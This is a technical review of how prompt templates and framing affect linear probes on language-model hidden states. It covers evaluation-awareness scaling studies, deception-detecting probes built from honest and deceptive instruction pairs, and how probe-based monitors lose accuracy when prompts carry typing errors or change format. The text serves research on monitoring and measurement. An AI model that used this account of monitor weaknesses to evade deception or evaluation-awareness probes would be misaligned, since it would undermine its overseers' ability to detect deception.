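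Farquhar and colleagues found no major benefit from using several templates at once instead of choosing one. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, several templates were slightly better than one for Chinchilla and T5. A single template was slightly better on film reviews with Chinchilla and on topic classification with T5. This is not surprising if the competing feature belongs to the items, because adding templates can dilute the effect of one template's wording, but a feature of the film reviews themselves, for example, will be present under every template.

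### Reversing the statement

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026, presented at AAAI-26) keeps the CCS loss but adds a test of the resulting probe. The paper pairs a harmful statement about a social group with a safe one, which is either the negation of the harmful statement or an independently worded alternative. Appending "Yes" and "No" to each statement gives four texts. A consistent probe should treat "Yes" after the safe statement like "No" after the harmful one.

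They measure this in two ways. Write p(s, Yes) for the probability given to the safe statement followed by "Yes", and use h for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

CI = p(s, Yes) · p(h, Yes) + p(s, No) · p(h, No)

It is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is

PC = ± ½ {[p(s, Yes) − p(h, No)]² + [p(s, No) − p(h, Yes)]²}

The sign is positive if the probe favours the same statement under both endings and negative if it does not. Ideally both measures are close to 0. But a probe that returns 0.5 for everything also has a PC of 0, with a CI of 0.5, so PC means little by itself. Sadiekh and colleagues report a median CI of 0.410, not far below the CI of that uninformative probe, for models with at least 2 billion parameters in cases where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy.

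Their control replaces the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322, while negated and independently worded pairs differed by only 0.030 in PC and 0.073 in CI. They conclude that the measures respond to meaning and not to surface patterns. The word "not" could hardly have revealed the label, since it appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. However, "ttt" also makes the sentence unnatural, so a control with an ordinary word that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as "really", would be more convincing. They also computed these averages only where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and measuring accuracy requires labels.

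Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to check consistency, not to make probes more accurate. Their check covers rewording of the statement but not changes to the template, which is always a bare "Yes" or "No". It also can't establish that the probe measures what the model believes. A probe for whether a text sounds socially acceptable would rate "Yes" as acceptable after the safe statement and "No" as acceptable after the harmful one, so it would do well on both measures. Pairs in which the more pleasant statement is false would separate acceptability from truth.

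## How much of a probe score belongs to the template

Researchers often use probe scores to compare models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) compared probe scores for evaluation awareness across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that larger models had higher scores. They describe the trend as a power law that could help forecast the awareness of future models.

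*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law in 11 models. In Gemma 2, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion.

Both groups followed the method of Nguyen and colleagues and appear to have built their directions from the same 203 short dialogues. They scored these directions on stages_oversight, the set of test-like and deployment-like prompts. Because each group used only one set of contrastive prompts, neither could tell whether its trend would hold with different wording.

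### Dividing a score into parts

Generalizability theory deals with this kind of problem. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in the 1960s for tests of people, where a mark depends on the examiner and the questions as well as on the person. The theory treats each such choice as a facet of the measurement and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from it. For a probe, the model is the object of measurement, and the template and the sample of items are facets. The score of model m under template t on item sample i is

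y(m, t, i) = μ + M(m) + T(t) + I(i) + MT(m, t) + MI(m, i) + TI(t, i) + e(m, t, i)

Here μ is the grand mean, and M(m) is how far model m's average score is above or below μ. T(t) is the amount by which template t raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction MT(m, t) is the further amount by which template t raises or lowers model m's score in particular. Suppose model A scores 0.70 and model B 0.62 under one template, but A scores 0.60 and B 0.68 under another. Testing on more items would make all four scores more precise, but which model scores higher would still depend on the template.

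If a researcher averages scores over k templates and n blocks of items, the reliability of the comparison between models is

reliability(k, n) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(e)/(kn)]

Each σ² is the variance of one term. A coefficient of 1 means that differences between the averages come entirely from the models. The coefficient leaves out the variance of T because a template that shifts every model equally doesn't change their ranking. Researchers who want a model's absolute level can use a stricter coefficient that also counts T, I and TI as error.

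The table uses invented variances: 4 for the model, 12 for the model-by-template interaction, 1 for the model-by-item interaction and 3 for the remainder.

| Templates | Item blocks | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.01 + 0.03) | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.64 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.06) | 0.75 |

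A hundred times as many items barely helps, because only k divides the 12. With one template, reliability can never exceed 4/16, or 0.25.

A good probe can have low reliability if the models hardly differ in the property, because σ²(m) is then small and even modest errors will be large by comparison. The same probe could be reliable on a more varied set of models.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

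Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was byte-identical across framings. For each pair, Noël computed the direction as the difference between the mean hidden states under the two framings, averaged over the prompt's tokens.

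Each direction's score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, measured on the 400 stages_oversight prompts. A score of 0.2 can therefore mean an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3, so a direction that ranks the prompts backwards can score as high as one that ranks them correctly. Both earlier scaling studies also ignored the sign.

The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the scores for three pairs that share one evaluation framing, in which human supervisors monitor the model for misconduct.

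| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| An application's ordinary traffic | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between size and awareness ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. A researcher who used only one pair could have reported that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it.

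The range is less dramatic than it looks, because a correlation over four points means little. In the last row, the negative trend comes entirely from the smallest model, as the other three have almost the same score. If four scores are random draws from a bell curve, their correlation with size is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. About 3.6 of 36 such correlations would then lie beyond ±0.9, and Noël found four. So the spread is roughly what we would expect if the scores had no relation to size.

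However, each framing pair gives much the same trend when the test prompts change, so the individual trends are not just noise from the choice of prompts. Noël split the test prompts into random halves and refitted each trend on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. Each model seems to respond to each pair in its own stable way, which is what a large model-by-template interaction means.

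Noël also points out that both earlier studies' published correlations fall inside this range. That is weak evidence that wording explains their disagreement, since almost any correlation lies between −0.988 and +0.939. If both groups used the same dialogues, the wording of the contrast can't have caused the disagreement. They tested different generations of models, and the markup around the dialogues may also have differed.

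### A direction made of template terms

Each of Noël's directions compares the same items in two framings, so the item terms cancel, as they do in the direction that Heidari and colleagues built from matched pairs. If the interaction is small, only the constant shift between the two templates remains. The direction should then be nearly the same across tasks but can differ across framing pairs. Noël's measurements fit this well. Directions from one framing pair on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, and the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the one from the full set. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749.

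Noël divided the variance of the directions into 27.3% common to all pairs, 39.9% specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% specific to the deployment framing. These shares imply that the average cosine of 0.3749 includes pairs with one framing in common. Based on the same shares, the cosine for two pairs with no framing in common should be only about 0.27.

The cosine between different pairs was almost as low, at 0.3520, when Noël used only the last token instead of the average over the prompt. That average includes the framing's own tokens, which could have made the directions differ.

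Noël's low cosines are compatible with the results of Poulis and colleagues, whose truth directions were closely aligned across differently worded questions. A truth direction comes from comparing true and false items within one template, so the template term cancels and only the interaction can change the direction. Noël's directions come from comparing two templates, so they consist mostly of the template term. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence about truth probes, but they matter for any probe built by contrasting instructions.

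### Shares of the variance

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one framing pair and one item sample, reliability was 0.018. The model-by-template interaction was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction, so using unlimited items would raise reliability only to 0.021. Using unlimited framing pairs with the same item sample would raise it to 0.541.

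The ranking of the four models also changed with the framing pair. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.066 across the 36 pairs. Manek's published AUROCs for these models differ by up to 0.102, but the models' average scores across all the pairs differed by at most 0.023.

Averaging over 36 pairs also helps less than averaging over 36 independent templates would, because the pairs come from only 12 texts. Noël estimated the full design's reliability at 0.257 when the analysis accounted for this, and at 0.629 when it treated the pairs as independent.

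Implementation choices mattered even more than the framings. The published descriptions of the method don't specify which layers count towards the maximum, whether to drop the start-of-text token and tokens that contain only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts, or how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the descriptions, and added them to the analysis as another facet. Differences between the versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest share of any component. At one point in the project, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result.

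That share depends on how much the 12 versions Noël chose differ from one another. Whatever the exact figure, another group could follow a published description faithfully and still get a different ranking of models.

### Control tasks and content-free directions

A high probe score means little unless we know what score the same procedure would give if there were nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

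A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could also learn arbitrary tags.

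The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. That inference fails when the format predicts the label. A probe that detects a multiple-choice layout would then score close to 100% on the real task and poorly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

Noël's directions need a different control because they aren't fitted to the test prompts and so can't memorize their labels. However, the procedure raises the score of any direction by taking the best of 24 or more layers and ignoring the sign of the ranking. The test prompts are also easy to tell apart by wording, since a classifier that used only word counts separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to evaluation, and words such as "write" and "message" pointed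 to deployment. The two surface cues that Nguyen and colleagues checked on this set don't account for most of this difference.

When two classes differ in this many ways, even a random direction will pick up part of the difference. Let δ be the vector between the class means and tr(Σ) the total variance within a class. Along a random direction, the expected squared separation is roughly

s² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

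Putting s into the formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2) gives a predicted average of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. Choosing the best layer raises the AUROC further.

To measure this effect for the published directions, Noël built content-free directions from the contrastive dialogues that Manek had released. Each dialogue gives a pair of hidden states, aᵢ and bᵢ, for its two possible answers. The real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The content-free version reverses a random selection of the pairs:

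d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ drawn at random from +1 and −1

The floor is the average score of 200 such directions. Manek's released code had two versions of the prompt, one with the instruction in the system turn and one with it in the user turn, and no record of which version produced the published scores. Noël therefore calculated the floor with both versions for four Qwen2.5 models. The floors were 70% to 116% of the published scores.

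None of the four models exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with both versions. One did with the system version, and two others did with the user version. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above its floor of 0.148 with one version, but only 0.18 standard deviations above its floor of 0.206 with the other. The 7-billion model's score of 0.190 was below both of its floors, 0.220 and 0.203.

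Given these floors, the published scores are poor evidence that the directions detect evaluation in particular. A floor at 70% of a score doesn't mean that 70% of the score is an artefact, because the effects of chance and of a real signal don't add up when the procedure takes a maximum. A model that scores below its floor may also represent evaluation well along some other direction.

Randomly reversing pairs works as a control only if the pairs vary enough. Each difference can be written as v + eᵢ, where v is common to all pairs and eᵢ is specific to one. After the reversals, the average contains a small random multiple of v plus the average of the specific parts, and both shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows. The reversed direction is therefore typically about as close to v as a single pair's difference is. For Manek's dialogues, the cosine between a single pair and the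 full direction was 0.138, so little of v remains in the reversed direction. For Noël's own framings it was 0.9925, so the reversed direction would nearly match the real one except in length and sign. The score ignores both, so the "content-free" direction would score about as well as the real one.

Noël also compared directions with their floors for a second concept, refusal of harmful requests. Only three of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the floor by two standard deviations. But scores on the refusal prompts were close to the maximum, so they had little room to exceed any floor.

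### The two published trends after correction

Larger models tend to have more layers to choose from, so taking the best layer's score could by itself make scores rise with model size. For the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues, Noël estimated how much this choice raises the score and subtracted it. The correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.83, which is compatible with anything from a very weak trend to a strong one.

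Noël could not apply the content-free control to these models, and nobody has repeated the experiment with other contrastive prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues varied the chat template for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the default template gave a much higher score than two alternatives. They suggest that the model's developers had optimized the default template. This is plausible, but the difference also means that part of the score depends on the markup. A follow-up by Singh and Chaudhary (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, again used one contrastive set and the same test prompts.

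Two of the score files that Noël reanalysed seem to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published relationship with size depends on which arrangement is right. Noël has asked the researchers about this and takes no position.

Manek's main claim was about the depth of the layer with the highest AUROC. In Qwen2.5, this layer was near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B models (relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97) and near the start in the 14B and 32B models (0.021 and 0.031). Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible from early layers.

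When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer ranged over 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the least stable one, because many layers had almost the same AUROC. Noël concludes that the data don't identify the depth of the peak. This seems right for most of the comparisons, though a move in peak depth from 0.97 to 0.02 is much larger than the median range. That difference could still be noise if the peak is unstable in those particular models.

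Even if the shift is real, Manek's explanation is doubtful. The 14-billion-parameter model's best AUROC, 0.754, came at a relative depth of 0.021, which corresponds to the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded hidden states at the entrance to each layer, so if that correspondence is right, the score came from token vectors before any attention had taken place. Each of these vectors depends only on its own token, so a prompt's average score is a weighted word count, which can't reflect an abstract understanding of the whole prompt. The result fits much better with the finding that word counts alone separate these prompts.

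### How far the figures carry over

Noël repeated the main experiment on two more model families. The Qwen2.5 reliability in the table differs slightly from 0.018 because the calculation follows the convention for the new families.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Range of correlations with size | −0.988 to +0.939 | −0.622 to +0.999 | −0.843 to +0.995 |
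| Framing pairs with a positive correlation | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| Model's share of the variance | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Reliability with one framing pair | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.263 |
| Model-by-template variance divided by model-by-item variance | 13.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 |

In all three families, the trend with model size was positive for some framing pairs and negative for others, and the model-by-template interaction was larger than the model's own share. But the model's share was about 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, so the 0.8% figure describes four checkpoints and does not hold generally. In OLMo-2, five of every six framing pairs gave a positive trend, which somewhat supports the idea that these scores rise with size.

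The number of templates needed to compare models with a reliability of 0.80, a conventional target, depends on which models are compared. Based on their variances, ten framing pairs would be enough for the OLMo-2 models, but no number would be enough for the Qwen2.5 models. If the Qwen2.5 models really differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest, about nine pairs would be enough.

Variance estimates from so few models are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to the behaviour of five models on safety benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël reports no interval for the 0.018. In a separate analysis of how well scores would generalize across model families, adding three small SmolLM2 models raised the coefficient from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher number because the new family contained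 only small models, so differences in size looked like differences between families.

Noël's paper is a single-author preprint, and Noël also wrote all the framings, which vary in meaning as well as wording. Being watched by supervisors for misconduct is different from taking a benchmark, and a model could reasonably represent the two differently. Some of the variance attributed to the template may therefore reflect real differences between kinds of evaluation. All the scores also come from one set of test prompts with a severe format confound, and the model's share could be larger on a better set.

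*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that differences between three prompting strategies, including their interactions with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources. The study analysed the outputs of language models, not their hidden states.

### Instruction pairs in deception probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent check with a different concept, deception, and trained probes. The probes learn from instruction pairs. The model receives a system prompt telling it to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a reply the experimenters wrote, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The same reply appears under both prompts, and a logistic regression learns to predict which prompt came before it. The experimenters leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether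 the finished statement is true.

They trained 2,000 such probes, varying four choices, and tested them on held-out examples from three deception datasets. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

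For Gemma, the remaining 23.6% was unexplained. The results were similar for two models of very different sizes, which is good evidence that instruction wording matters a lot for these probes.

The exact share depends on how widely each choice varied. The experimenters tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of Gemma, but their instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forged evidence. They also wrote seven control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. Including any of these in the analysis would have increased the share, since a probe for jokes should be bad at detecting lies.

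Natarajan and colleagues take the dominance of the instructions as a sign that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. A simpler explanation is that each statement appears under both prompts, so its item term cancels and the direction comes mostly from the shift between the two prompts. Changing the statements should then have little effect, whatever that shift represents, just as a new set of tasks hardly changed Noël's directions.

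Testing the probes on deception that has another source gives better evidence. The probe trained on the original prompt pair, which tells the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On MASK questions where the model faces pressure to lie about something it knows, it scored 0.374, so it ranked lies below honest answers more often than not. A probe trained on a pair about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one scored 0.697 on the same questions.

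Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this used the test labels. Choosing one pair in advance, on separate examples, gave 0.721. To check whether the best pair had won by luck, Natarajan and colleagues divided each dataset in half and found the best pair on the first half. That pair was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. As with Noël's trends, much of the difference between templates persists when the items change.

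They also wrote new scenarios for each of 16 types of deception. The probe built for a type ranked among the top three on that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. This supports their advice to match the instructions to the kind of deception a monitor should catch. However, several probes did well on many types, which suggests that these probes detect much of the same thing.

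Natarajan and colleagues ran each analysis of variance on a single model, so the instruction pair's 71% share of variance is not comparable to Noël's interaction between model and template. That share includes any advantage that a pair has in every model, which would not affect comparisons between models. Ranking the instruction pairs on both Gemma and Llama would separate such shared advantages from those specific to one model, but for Llama they report only the variance shares.

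## Choosing, randomizing and reporting templates

How many templates an experiment needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

The easiest claim to support is that a linear probe can recover a property at all, since one template is enough. The researcher may pick whichever template works best, as long as the final score comes from items that weren't used to choose it. A low score is much weaker evidence that a probe can't recover the property, because another template might have worked.

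To claim that one direction works for many templates, the researcher has to fix the probe's weights and test it on templates that were not in the training data. Poor transfer between pairs of templates doesn't refute the claim, because a probe trained on all of them may still do well on each. Ying and colleagues found this pattern with datasets.

Comparing models requires giving every model the same items in the same set of templates. If each model gets its own best template, the choice of template becomes part of the score. *Mind Your Format* (2024) ranked 30 templates by how well 19 base models answered under them, and only a few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best templates. That result concerns outputs, not hidden states. If the probe direction comes from contrasting two framings, the experiment needs to vary both, because changing either one could reverse the trend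 with model size that Noël measured in Qwen2.5.

Evidence that a monitor will work in deployment should come from tests on the prompt formats used there, with a threshold set in advance. AUROC can stay high even when the monitor performs worse at the chosen threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to separate malicious from benign prompts, then added about three small typing errors to each test prompt. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

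### Four policies

| Policy | Prompts for 500 items | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eliciting template | 500 | Showing that a probe can recover a property | The probe may read the model's coming answer |
| The deployment template | 500 | A monitor for one fixed format | The probe may fail when developers change the format |
| A random template for each item | 500 | Training for varied formats on a small budget | Template effects are mixed up with differences between items |
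| Every item in all 12 templates | 6,000 | Measuring transfer and comparing models | Twelve times the computation |

An eliciting template gives the model a question to answer, so the fair comparison for a probe is with the model's answer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) wraps the text in the same question for its probes and its baseline, which is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If the baseline had used a weaker prompt, the probes' advantage might have come from the wording.

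Testing a probe on the deployment template gives the most relevant score if the system never changes. But few systems stay the same for long, because developers edit system prompts and some chat templates insert the current date. A sensible compromise is to train the probe on the current format and also test it on several plausible future ones.

A monitor can use an eliciting template in deployment without changing the model's reply. While a model processes a conversation, the software stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. David and colleagues' method copies these results, adds a short fixed suffix to the copy and applies the probe there, while the model replies from the original. On the prompts with typing errors, this reduced the loss from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6. The suffix moves the probe a few tokens away from the errors, whose effect on hidden states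 fades quickly. It adds a little computation for every message, and the probe has to be trained with the suffix in place.

Giving each item one random template takes no more compute than using a single template throughout, but if the Paris statement gets a low score under template 7, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is the statement, the template or the combination. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that combinations of phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in models' outputs on individual examples. If hidden states behave similarly, much of a template's effect probably depends on the item, and researchers can measure that only by running the same items under several templates.

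Running 6,000 prompts takes little compute when the statements are short and the model has 8 billion parameters, so pairing every item with every template should be the default. Random assignment makes more sense when each item is long, such as the full record of an agent's work.

### Assigning templates to items

Templates have to be assigned randomly and independently of the label, because otherwise the template becomes a format confound. This can happen by accident, for example when a file alternates between true and false statements and a script cycles through eight templates in order. Every true statement then gets an odd-numbered template and every false one gets an even-numbered template, so a probe that detects only the template would be 100% accurate.

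Shuffling the items before assigning templates removes the systematic link between template and label but leaves small imbalances. If 400 items, half of them true, are split evenly among eight templates, each template will typically get between 22 and 28 true items out of 50. A probe that memorized the more common label under each template would be right on about 55% of its training items. That advantage disappears on new items with fresh assignments, but the imbalance can still change the direction the probe learns. The researcher can avoid the imbalance by shuffling the true and false items separately and giving each template exactly 25 of each.

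Both members of a contrast pair should get the same template. Otherwise, the difference between them would include the change in template.

To test whether a probe works on new templates, the researcher has to keep whole templates out of training. Random assignment doesn't do this. If the data is split by item, all eight templates appear in both the training and test sets, so the score measures transfer to new items only. The held-out templates also have to stay out of the choice of layer, regularization and threshold, since picking the layer that does best on them slightly fits the probe to them.

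Probes can perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. David and colleagues drew their prompts from 29 datasets. With an ordinary five-way split, in which every dataset contributed to both training and testing, AUROC was 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for five kinds of probe, even on prompts without typing errors. Datasets differ in subject as well as format, so changing only the template may lower AUROC by less.

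### A protocol with 500 items and 12 templates

Suppose a researcher has 500 statements about cities, half of them true, and wants to know whether one truth probe works across templates. The results below are invented.

The 12 templates should differ in kind. Poulis and colleagues found closely matching directions for differently worded questions, so using 12 rewordings of one question would make transfer look easy. The researcher writes three questions, three instructions to read, three system prompts and three few-shot contexts, then holds out one of each and trains on the other eight. This tests transfer to new wordings of familiar kinds. To test transfer to an unfamiliar kind, the researcher would hold out all three templates of that kind.

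The items go into five folds of 100, with all statements about one city in the same fold. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) likewise keeps all records from an agent task together, and it computes the scaling of hidden states from training data only.

For each fold, the researcher trains one probe for each of the eight training templates on the other 400 items. A ninth, mixed probe also gets 400 prompts, 50 from each template, so any advantage it has comes from the variety of templates and not from more data. The researcher then scores all nine probes on the 100 held-out items under all 12 templates and averages over folds.

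Testing each of the eight single-template probes on all 12 test templates gives a transfer matrix with 96 cells. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) uses this type of matrix with training tasks along one side and test tasks along the other. The table shows the AUROCs for the four held-out templates, next to each probe's score on its own training template. For the mixed probe, the training-template score is the average over its eight training templates.

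| Training template | Own template | New question | New instruction | New system prompt | New few-shot | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Question 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Instruction 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Instruction 2 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| System prompt 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
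| System prompt 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Few-shot 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot 2 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Mixed | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The single-template probes average 0.95 under their own templates and 0.78 under the held-out ones, with a worst case of 0.59. Testing each probe only under its own template would hide this drop. The mixed probe averages 0.88, with a worst score of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.068 across the four templates. Probes trained on few-shot prompts do better than the mixed probe on the new few-shot template, so they are a better choice for someone who expects only few-shot prompts.

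A paper that reports a probe's worst score across templates also needs to report how many templates it tested, because the minimum tends to fall as more are tested. If scores follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, the lowest of four will be about 0.81 on average and the lowest of 12 about 0.77.

The mean needs an interval that treats the templates as a sample. Resampling only the 500 items would put it between about 0.85 and 0.91, but that interval applies only to these four templates. With four templates, the standard error from the choice of templates is 0.068/√4 = 0.034. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives

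0.88 ± 3.18 × 0.034, or about 0.77 to 0.99

even before the uncertainty from the items. A bootstrap can combine the two sources by drawing both items and templates with replacement and recomputing the mean thousands of times. But four templates allow only 35 different draws, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance between them by a quarter on average, so its interval will be too narrow.

It is better to repeat the experiment three times, holding out a different four of the 12 templates each time. If the spread stayed the same and the 12 scores were independent, the interval from templates would narrow to about 0.84 to 0.92. But the scores may not be independent, because the rounds share training templates. Also, if few-shot prompts are always hard, the scores from three few-shot templates are worth closer to one independent score than three.

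These intervals describe how a trained probe performs on new templates. Intervals for a claim about the training method must also account for the choice of the eight training templates, which requires resampling those templates and refitting the probes.

The AUROCs in the table compare items within one template. A monitor that applies a single threshold to all formats also needs an AUROC pooled across templates, because a constant shift in one template's scores leaves its own AUROC unchanged but can lower the pooled one. Suppose the average scores of true and false statements differ by 2 within a template, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The AUROC within that template is 0.998. If each template also shifts all its scores by a constant, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 2 across templates, the pooled AUROC is about 0.75.

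### Does training on mixed templates help?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that it does. If templates are balanced across the labels, a difference of class means over k templates is

d = [b̄(true) − b̄(false)] + average over templates of [c̄(true, t) − c̄(false, t)]

The first part is common to all templates. The second averages the parts specific to each template, which partly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. Suppose the common part and each specific part have length 1 and all are at right angles. The cosine between the mixed direction and the direction under a new template is then

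1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/k))

This is 0.50 for one training template, 0.67 for eight and 0.71 for an unlimited number. Most of the gain comes from the first few templates. After that, the value is limited by the part specific to the new template, which training on other templates cannot supply.

Training on several templates has a further benefit for logistic regression when the hidden states aren't centred by template. The constant shifts between templates add variance within each class, so the fitted weights tend to avoid the directions in which templates differ.

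There is little direct evidence on template choice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. With Mistral-7B, they compared a single template, a random choice from at least ten templates, and a standardized version that put the varied text inside a fixed frame ending in "Is the statement factually correct?"

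The table shows what share each probe recovered of the gap between a floor based on Bob's answers and a ceiling based on the truth.

| Probe | One template | Random mixture | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of class means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
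| Average of all nine methods | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Mallen and colleagues conclude that mixing templates makes knowledge harder to extract linearly and that the fixed frame mitigates this. The averages support them, but nearly all of the drop occurs in methods that find a direction without truth labels. The four unsupervised results fall from an average of 0.46 with one template to about zero with the mixture, while the average for the five supervised methods falls only from 0.76 to 0.74. The fixed frame lowers the supervised average to 0.65. A likely reason for the unsupervised drop is that differences between templates became the most prominent feature of the contrast pairs, as inserted words did in the "Banana" experiment. A researcher with labels therefore loses little by mixing templates, and one without labels should normalize each template separately or use a fixed frame.

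This experiment doesn't show whether mixing helps on new templates, because the training and test prompts appear to have come from the same mixture.

The research group EleutherAI tested its more direct method, VINC-S, on the same benchmark. VINC-S penalizes a probe for giving different scores to paraphrases of one statement and removes linear information about which paraphrase the model received. The best settings reached a transfer AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of class means. The team describes all the effects as small and says the paraphrase penalty "might be slightly useful". The team also averaged each statement's score over its paraphrases at test time, which any researcher with a crossed design can do.

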